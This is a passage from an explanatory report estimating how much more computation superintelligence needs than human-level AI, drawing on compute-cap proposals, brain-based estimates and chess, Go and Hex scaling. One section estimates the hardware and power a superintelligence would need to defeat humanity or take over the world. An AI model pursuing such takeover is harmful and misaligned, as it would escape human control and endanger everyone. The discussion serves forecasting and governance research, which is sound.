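If the computation used for AI grows tenfold a year, superintelligence that needs ten times as much computation as human-level AI would arrive one year after it, and superintelligence that needs a thousand times as much would arrive three years after it. These times would be shorter if AI speeds up its own development. A ban that takes effect at human level might leave barely enough time for enforcement if the gap is small, but if the gap is large, people would go without useful and possibly safe systems for several years.

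Marcus prefers a rule from Anthony Aguirre that avoids defining superintelligence. It would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could align, control and oversee those systems. The rule would shift the burden of proof to developers, but it would need an authority able to judge their evidence and a way to define "current frontier" as AI advances.

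### Capping training compute

A November 2025 proposal for an international agreement led by the United States and China would limit training compute, because developers can calculate it before training starts, while regulators can test a system's abilities only once the system exists. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers could carry out smaller runs, but those above 10²² FLOP would be monitored.

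The separate limit on post-training prevents a developer from making a powerful existing model considerably more capable while staying under the overall cap. The caps are deliberately low, which leaves some room for error about how much computation dangerous systems need. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold and a hundredth of the one in S. 2938. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe, so the low cap would mainly affect new models.

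Inspectors would enforce the caps by tracking chips and checking what they were used for. The proposal would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40% of their peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone with a small hidden cluster could not break the main cap quickly.

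Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed cap on training computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will take about two and a half years. These times may be too short, because gains that appear only in very large training runs would help less under a cap.

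To address this problem, the proposal would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and let officials revise the thresholds. The research ban would be much harder to verify than the cap. Developers could have made half of the past innovations in the catalogue described earlier with eight H100s, half the size of the smallest cluster inspectors would monitor. So inspectors would need other evidence, such as interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

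A cap on training also doesn't limit how many copies of a permitted model someone runs or how long each copy spends on a problem. If many human-level copies working together could amount to a superintelligence, inspectors would have to monitor inference compute too. The 10²⁴ FLOP figure is a safety margin chosen for today's methods, so it can't be used to estimate how much computation superintelligence needs.

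## Estimates from the size and computing power of brains

For most of the history of AI research, the human brain was the only system with human-level general intelligence, so researchers used it to estimate how much computation such intelligence needs. A count of the brain's operations per second gives a rough figure for the computing power needed to run human-level AI. Comparing larger and smaller brains might suggest how much more computation AI would need to go well beyond human level.

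### Counting the brain's operations

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

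This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec also assumed very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, since 1,000 instructions a second per neuron is probably too few to simulate neurons one at a time. He checked his result against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so the two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible but could not measure it.

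In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and calculated a higher one by counting signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) each, 100 signals a second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same message.

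A rate of 100 signals a second per synapse now looks far too high. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses 0.1 to 1. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods of estimation, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

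The brain's energy supply sets another limit. Ralph Merkle calculated in *Brain limits* that a nerve impulse uses at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for each millimetre it jumps along an insulated fibre. A brain running on 10 watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such jumps a second. Converting jumps into computations also requires guessing how far signals travel between synapses.

Computers passed the lowest of these figures long ago. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L did so by 2005. He also made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them, but they did not. So we cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive from the brain's FLOP/s alone.

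Carlsmith's estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match a brain also can't be used to work out the compute gap, because the gap is a ratio. If matching a brain took ten times more FLOP/s than he estimates, the requirements for human-level AI and for superintelligence would probably both rise tenfold, and the gap would stay the same.

### A few doublings of speed

In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, including science and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects and they do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

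Bostrom argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. Like Good, he expected AI systems to help build better ones, and he thought funding would rise as the benefits grew. Once one system had mastered a field, others could copy its skills without repeating the training. Even if nobody improved the software, faster processors would make the AI think faster. Processor speed was then doubling about every 18 months, so a few doublings would produce what he called weak superintelligence, essentially the speed superintelligence of his 2014 book.

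Three doublings would make the system eight times as fast, using eight times the FLOP/s. They would have taken four and a half years at the rate Bostrom assumed, and would take about eleven months if computation grew tenfold a year. That gap is very small, but an ordinary mind running faster does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it need not be smarter than the best human brains at anything. In a 2005 postscript, he distinguished weak superintelligence from a strong kind that is "functionally superior to human intelligence". He suggested that somebody might create the strong kind by copying a human mind onto a fast computer and improving its design, but he did not estimate how much computation that would take.

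Speed has also become harder to increase. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out that since 2004 chipmakers had barely increased how fast a processor can do operations one after another. Newer chips mostly do more operations at the same time, which speeds up a single mind less.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Bostrom's calculation covers speed but not quality of thought. For quality, people often compare humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large by Yudkowsky's figure, and closer to three times by some others, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If such a small increase in size can make so much difference, another might take AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

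Yudkowsky thinks the size ratio "tells us very little", because most of the differences between the two species' brains are almost certainly in their algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly under strong selection pressure. If a brain four times as large had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into *Homo sapiens*, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did.

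However, he argues that the fossil record rules out a need for enormous amounts of hardware. Over about five million years, our ancestors' brains grew fourfold rather than a hundredfold, even though better algorithms might have needed more hardware. This is evidence against theories in which steady gains in intelligence require repeatedly multiplying the hardware.

Yudkowsky adds an argument based on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If better algorithms had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, evolution should have shrunk the brain. The brain grew instead, so the improved algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Better software might similarly make extra chips more useful to an AI developer.

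The step from chimpanzee to human multiplied effective compute by about four through hardware and by an unknown factor through software. If Yudkowsky is right about algorithms, the software factor matters more, and a forecast that used only the fourfold figure would omit most of the gap.

Culture is another reason for caution. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can talk and write, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned, and achievements like Moon rockets depend on the knowledge of many people. If becoming able to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, a larger artificial brain would not get the same benefit again.

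Yudkowsky replies to this objection that even if chimpanzees could pass on everything they knew, they would probably never understand linear algebra, so individual ability matters too. People may also be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since AI systems could transfer complete skills to one another, like thousands of Einsteins who could read each other's minds. The first small amount of sharing may have brought most of the benefit, but the printing press seems to have helped civilisation more than that theory would predict, although it only spread knowledge more efficiently. Yudkowsky is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are in the past.

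If culture explains much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, comparing the two overstates what extra computation can do. AI systems of all sizes already train on a large part of the written record, so a system that matches people has already had most of the benefit that writing gave our ancestors, though it could still gain an advantage by copying skills faster.

### Brain size and IQ

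Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy starts from data suggesting that, among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, because 1.1²⁴ is roughly 10, and at 5 points each they add up to 120 points. Davidson describes this step as "extrapolating heroically".

He converts the increase in brain size into training compute in two ways. If a brain ten times as large learns for the same number of years, it performs ten times as many operations over its lifetime, so the gap is one order of magnitude. But if developers train the larger model on proportionally more data, as they usually do, the gap is two orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing the gap takes one year in the first case and two in the second.

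Davidson used the calculation to estimate a different gap, from AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to AGI. It was one of several pieces of evidence, and his overall estimate was larger. Applying the calculation to the gap between AGI and superintelligence assumes that the same pattern continues above human level.

There are several reasons to doubt that it does. One is that brain size does not determine ability across species. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins lack human-level language or abstract understanding, even though their cortex (the outer layer of the brain, which does most of the high-level processing) is much bigger than a person's.

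Even within our species, larger brains may not cause higher IQ scores. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3 and warns that childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites could affect both. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, a correlation of 0.3 means that people with 10% larger brains score about 4.5 points higher on average. This is close to Davidson's 5, so his calculation seems to treat the entire correlation as an effect of size. The table shows how the answer changes if size causes only part of it.

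| IQ points caused by a 10% larger brain | Brain size needed for 120 more points | Training compute, same learning time | Training compute, data grows with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2.5 | 100 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | 100,000 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

If the effect of size were half as large, the gap would be twice as many orders of magnitude. A modest error in the data could therefore turn a gap of one or two years into a much longer one.

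The extrapolation also goes far outside the data. Nearly all adult brains are within about 30% of the average size, or roughly three steps of 10%, but the calculation takes 24 such steps. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many contemporaries considered the cleverest person alive, did not seem to have a brain even twice the average size. He adds that a brain 25% larger than average cannot automatically be superintelligent, because some people already have brains that large.

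The biggest problem is the IQ scale. Test designers set the average at 100 and assign other scores according to how rare a performance is. A score of 220 would be eight standard deviations above average, which about one person in 1.6 quadrillion would reach. Among the eight billion people alive, the highest score would be around 195. So an IQ of 220 has no agreed meaning, and we can't infer anything definite from adding 120 points about what a system could do. Such a system might be slightly better than von Neumann at mathematics or incomparably better.

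The starting point matters here too. If human-level AI corresponds to an IQ of 160 instead of 100, reaching 220 means gaining only 60 points. By Davidson's rule, that requires a brain about 3.2 times as large, which halves his original gaps to either half an order of magnitude or one order of magnitude.

The conversion in which data grows with size is closer than his other one to how companies build AI today. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 20 years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about half that in training and was far less capable than an adult. The other conversion, which gives a smaller gap, would make more sense for a future AI that learned as efficiently as a person.

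### One graphics card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, put a 75% probability on a single gaming PC being able to run human-level AI at human speed (*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, 2023). The PC would have an Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top consumer graphics card. His standard for "human-level" is high, since the AI must be able to invent new science and technology as well as von Neumann could. But his estimate is for three years after the method becomes widely known, when researchers have had time to make it efficient.

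Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and chooses the lower figures. He assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signal a second, and one FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He expects the true requirement to be much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers could run the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

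In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to emulate it perfectly struggled to run games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although less exact emulators had worked well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Perfect emulation thus needed about 120 times the processor speed that the less exact emulators did. The example supports Byrnes's general point, but the programmers knew what the console was supposed to do, whereas nobody yet knows the brain's learning method in enough detail to write a shortcut.

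Other people's guesses were very different. Byrnes reports that 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-parity AI five years after its first demonstration. He suspects that their standard was lower than his, and that an enormous language model might meet it by brute force. At the low end, he quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995.

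The PC must also hold what the AI knows. Byrnes first estimated that a brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes (GB) of knowledge. He guessed that GPT-3, compressed to 100 GB, contained about 100 times more vocabulary and facts than any person, and that such knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his 75% probability, but the change weakens his case. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and can read about 1,000 GB a second, so it could go through 10 GB of knowledge a hundred times a second, but it could not hold 100 GB. If, as Byrnes thinks, most knowledge is unused at any moment, the PC could perhaps keep some of it in slower memory.

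Jacob Cannell, who makes his own forecasts by comparing brains with AI, objected in the comments on Byrnes's post that a graphics card cannot reach its full speed when modeling a brain. Cards reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or more only when they multiply dense grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the neurons around it, so a grid of the brain's possible connections would be mostly zeros, and the card would waste most of its work on them. Cannell counted 10¹⁵ entries in the grid, updated 100 times a second, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

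Cannell saw a second obstacle in memory speed. To run one mind, a card must fetch the strength of each connection from memory every time it uses that connection, which takes about one byte per FLOP. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the system would need a hundred RTX 4090s just to read its memory fast enough. Cannell did not think compressing the knowledge would help. A compact network uses all its parameters at every step, while the brain's larger network uses only a few, so compression saves memory but requires more computation.

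Byrnes answered by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and general concepts, that tenth uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP on a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the brain's bulky way of storing knowledge saved computation, the brain should need less than GPT-3, but by this estimate it needs about ten times as much. Cannell replied that the two were equal within the uncertainty, and that the brain had learned language from perhaps a hundredth as much data. The comparison cannot settle the dispute, because it relies on a guess that one pass through GPT-3 equals one human thought.

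Cannell is probably right about what it would take to run the brain's own network on today's chips. Byrnes expects programmers to use a more efficient method instead, but they would first have to discover one. Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is therefore a safe upper limit only if such a method exists and somebody finds it.

AI could cross the compute gap faster if a human-level mind needs one card rather than a hundred, though the size of the gap as a ratio would hardly change. If one card is enough, the world already has enough chips to run a very large number of human-level minds, and a developer could gather far more computation without waiting for new factories.

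### From one mind to a superintelligence

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, went further and predicted that one consumer graphics card could train human-level AI as well as run it. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. As an example, he imagines a million copies of von Neumann that think extremely fast, have larger brains and share their thoughts directly.

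He thinks that once brain-like AI can do anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A single training run might cross both thresholds in the same week. Researchers could add neurons, increase speed, make the system more curious or let copies combine what they had learned. If he is right, the gap in training compute might be very small, although running a million copies would still take at least a million times the inference compute of one.

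All of this concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. Byrnes does not think language models will ever become superintelligent, because they get most of their power from imitating human writing, which limits them to what people already know. Recent research results from AI, such as the proof about fluid flow mentioned earlier, are evidence against a firm limit. In July 2026 he added that the many algorithmic gains people report for language models, to the extent that they are real, come largely from those models' dependence on data and computation. He therefore does not expect brain-like AI to need a similarly long series of improvements.

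In a strong objection to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter expected somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If so, the first human-level AI would need far more computation than Byrnes's estimate, and a single card would be enough only for a later, more efficient generation.

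Cannell doubts that AI could improve so quickly without better hardware. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that good programmers soon reach the limit of what a machine can do. Even the cleverest engineer could not run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600, a console from 1977. One commenter objected that the same reasoning seemed to imply that humans could not have pulled far ahead of other animals. Cannell attributes much of that lead to culture, since language lets people learn from their ancestors' experience as well as their own. Another commenter expected software to yield one to three orders of magnitude of improvement before hardware became the obstacle.

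In a forum discussion, Cannell supposed that an efficient AI matching one human brain would need about 10 graphics processors and 10 kilowatts of power, and that a superintelligence able to defeat humanity would need the equivalent of 10 billion brains. On these assumptions, the superintelligence would need 100 billion processors and 100 terawatts, roughly five times as much power as humanity uses from all sources. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would reduce that to 100 megawatts, but he did not expect one soon.

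Cannell assumed 10 billion brains because he defined superintelligence as exceeding all of humanity, including its computers and other AI systems. He accepted that taking over the world would probably require less. Critics replied that human groups cooperate badly, that most people spend their time on things other than technology, and that no number of average people can replace an expert at some tasks. One critic thought 10 million simulated humans would probably be enough, which would reduce the power to 100 gigawatts, and considered the original figure at least 100,000 times too high. Dividing it by 100,000 leaves 100,000 brain-equivalents, which would need a million processors and one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

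Cannell and Byrnes disagree by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100 about the hardware needed for one human-level mind. Their examples of superintelligence differ much more. One is 10 billion brains, which is 10,000 times as many as the million copies of von Neumann in the other.

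## Chess and Go: computation measured between human and superhuman play

Nobody has measured a brain much cleverer than the cleverest person's, so estimates based on brains have to extrapolate beyond the human range. Chess and Go programs, by contrast, began far below the best players, beat world champions in 1997 and 2016 respectively, and kept improving. People recorded both the programs' strength and the computation they used.

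### The Elo scale

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Elo ratings show how far ahead one player is of another, unlike the percentiles that Morris and colleagues use. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player 200 points ahead should average 0.76 per game, one 400 points ahead 0.91, and one 800 points ahead 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

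Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3547 in 2021. That is 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any person had reached by then, so Carlsen should score about 2% against it. The gap is approximate, because ratings are comparable only between players who have met or shared opponents, and top programs now play mostly other programs. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, because a person would have to play it until they had at least a few draws and wins.

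### Chess: smaller gains at higher strength

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. Good programs skip most of the unpromising moves, but each extra move they look ahead still multiplies the computation.

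Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase, to plan the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. However, later programs had better software as well as faster computers, so the 242-point estimate includes some of the gains from software.

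Experiments that keep the program fixed avoid this problem. In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a chess programming forum, a tester played the program Komodo 9.3 against a copy of itself that had twice the thinking time. The first doubling added 144 points, the fourth 101 and the eighth 51. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the forum user hippke (2021) found an even steeper decline for Stockfish 8. Raising its search from 4,300 to 8,500 positions per move added 335 points, but raising it from 8.7 million to 17.5 million added 14.

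Much of this decline comes from draws. Two very strong programs starting from a balanced position draw nearly every game, and draws narrow the gap between their ratings. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points.

The measured value of computation in chess depends partly on how people set up the contest. Blass writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top programs now gain almost nothing from a doubling of speed. But in a test listed in Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 17.1 gained 29 Elo points from 20% more time, which would be about 110 points per doubling if the rate held. About half of those games had a winner, far more than when top programs start from balanced positions. Testers often use openings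 that favour one side to get more decisive games.

Chess ratings also have a ceiling. In *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek (2025) tested five versions of Stockfish and saw their ratings level off close to 4000 on his scale, while another forum member suggested 4500. Kominek explains that chess games are short, so once two programs make only about one mistake per thousand moves, there are almost no errors left to exploit. If games lasted a million moves, further levels of skill would be possible.

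### How much came from software

By hippke's estimate, Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary home computer from 1997. PC chess programs did not actually reach that level until about 2006.

Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a typical time for one move. According to hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 needs only about 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2850, close to Kasparov's. The ratio of roughly 400,000 is very approximate because the two programs do different amounts of work per position, but most of the reduction must have come from better selection of moves to examine and more accurate evaluation of positions.

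In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke separated the contributions of software and hardware from 2013 to 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Over the same period, a good home processor became about 8 times as fast. Effective compute therefore rose about 256-fold, roughly doubling each year, and software accounted for five of the eight doublings.

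Software's share in Elo was between 50% and 70%. An eightfold speedup raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list with many programs, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. Matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences. All of hippke's games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

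The advantage of better chess software can grow with thinking time. According to the Stockfish project's *Useful data*, version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. The second figure seems to be an extrapolation, because the listed matches give version 14 at most eight times as long, and version 17 is still ahead. If that figure is right, chess software resembles the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run.

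Kominek's measurements also show larger gains from software than from hardware speed. But he says in a later post that the Stockfish team develops the program on what amounts to a supercomputer cluster, so it took a lot of computation for experiments to find the improvements that run on a phone. He doubts that anyone can fully separate the two causes. Stockfish has continued to improve. Version 17.1 gained up to 20 points over its predecessor in 2025, and version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 over version 17.

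### Go: four versions of AlphaGo

Go has many more possible moves than chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 19 years later. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the version that beat him used about 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess computer Deep Blue.

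For Go programs since 1990, they found a gain of 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in chess. But computing power explained only 49% of the variation. The successive versions of AlphaGo help show why. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated them in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Version | Notable result | Hardware used to play | Elo |
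|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 against top professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee and was 1,446 Elo points stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute some of the gains in efficiency to hardware and the more recent ones to better algorithms. A new type of neural network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added around 600 more. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, gaining those 1,200 points from hardware alone would have taken about 75,000 times as much computing power.

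AlphaGo Zero was also far stronger than any person. *truth from zero* (2017) puts its lead over the best human players at more than 1,500 rating points, while the ratings Thompson and colleagues use imply a lead of about 1,300.

The trained network reached this level only with the help of search. When it played the move it rated most likely, without looking ahead, its Elo was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's and about as good as a professional's. Search added 2,130 points with no further training, which made the network far better than any human. In self-play, 1,600 simulated continuations took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds probably allowed between 10,000 and 20,000. That implies a gain of roughly 500 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute.

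### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played random moves at first. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and a prediction of who will win (v). Training repeats three steps.

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it uses the network to guide a search, which produces a new set of move probabilities, π. These usually favour stronger moves than p does, because the search has examined the consequences.
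2. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

In mathematical terms, training reduces this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The sum is over all possible moves. In the last term, θ stands for the network's parameters and c is a constant. This term discourages very large parameters, which helps the network handle positions it was not trained on.

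Human games therefore don't limit what the program can learn. To test how much this mattered, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. The final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that were previously unknown.

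*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train its networks. It won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

These results are evidence that AI can go beyond human concepts, at least where a program can generate its own experience and check the outcome.

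### Hex: separating training from playing

AlphaGo's versions differed in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a more controlled experiment with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, and changing the board size makes it easier or harder.

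Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the models and had the snapshots for each board size play one another, 1,024 games per pair. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could also measure how far each model was from perfect play. All the training took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

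On every board, the best models played at random until training compute passed a threshold, then gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until they reached perfect play. When Jones rated the models only by their games against a single top model, the gain was 600 points per tenfold increase. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards predicted those from larger ones well.

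Jones also varied how much the models searched when playing. A model trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute, down to the point where it did almost no search. The same improvement in Hex could therefore count as a tenfold gap in training compute or a fifteenfold gap in inference compute. Jones thinks the two substitute so easily because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

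In Hex, a model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of its games. A toy model gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers, with twice as many draws for twice the computation, and whoever draws the highest number wins. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, similarly suggested in Kominek's thread that the odds of winning at chess rise almost in direct proportion to computation. Direct proportion would mean a gain of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation. The historical gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by only about four, and the gains at high strength are smaller still.

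Jones warned that the smooth improvement might be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also board games with simple rules.

### From the champion's level to 400 and 800 points above

If each tenfold increase in computation adds s Elo points in a game, gaining a lead of L points takes 10^(L/s) times as much computation. Doubling the lead squares this factor. The table applies the formula to a program that starts as strong as the world champion. For Hex, this starting point is hypothetical because Jones did not compare his models with people.

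| Basis | Kind of computation | Points per tenfold increase | 400 points ahead | 800 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's designers | Playing | 200 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | Playing | 242 | 45 times | 2,000 times |
| Go programs since 1990 | Playing | 246 | 42 times | 1,800 times |
| Hex models | Training | 500 | 6 times | 40 times |

These rows assume a constant slope. For chess, the experiments with a fixed program give a better estimate because they account for how the gains from extra computation shrink. Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 positions per move for a rating of 2850 and 2.8 million for 3250, 34 times as many. Komodo's results also give a factor of 34, using one forum member's conversion to a standard rating list. The close match is partly luck, because hippke's measurements were noisy. If computation grew tenfold a year, a 34-fold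 increase would take about a year and a half.

The second 400 points take much more computation. A rating of 3650 lies beyond both sets of measurements. At 3300, Stockfish 8 was gaining 14 points per doubling of computation. Even if that gain stopped shrinking, Stockfish would need about 25 more doublings to reach 3650, for a total of roughly six billion times the computation it needed at 2850.

Better software made a billions-fold increase in computation unnecessary. By 2021 Stockfish 14 was rated 3745 on a list for fast games while examining about 37 million positions per move, roughly twice as many as Stockfish 8 at its strongest in hippke's table. The ratings come from different lists and the newer program does more work per position, but a twofold increase in positions is still far smaller than a factor of billions. An estimate of the compute gap between human-level AI and superintelligence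 that holds software fixed could be far too high for the same reason.

### Do the results apply to general intelligence?

Multiplying computation also brings steady gains outside games. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The same increase added 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale for predicting protein shapes, though they had data for only five systems. Language models improve with computation in a broadly similar way. But these gains can't be converted into Elo points, so we can't use them to estimate how much computation would put a general system as far above people as Stockfish is.

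Games are also unusually easy to practise. Their rules are exact, and a computer can determine who won with certainty and very little computation. Most research, management and politics have no similar rules or test of success. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed about 80 years. Mathematics is closer to a game because software can check formal proofs, so AI might surpass people through self-generated practice sooner there than in fields where feedback is slow or disputed.

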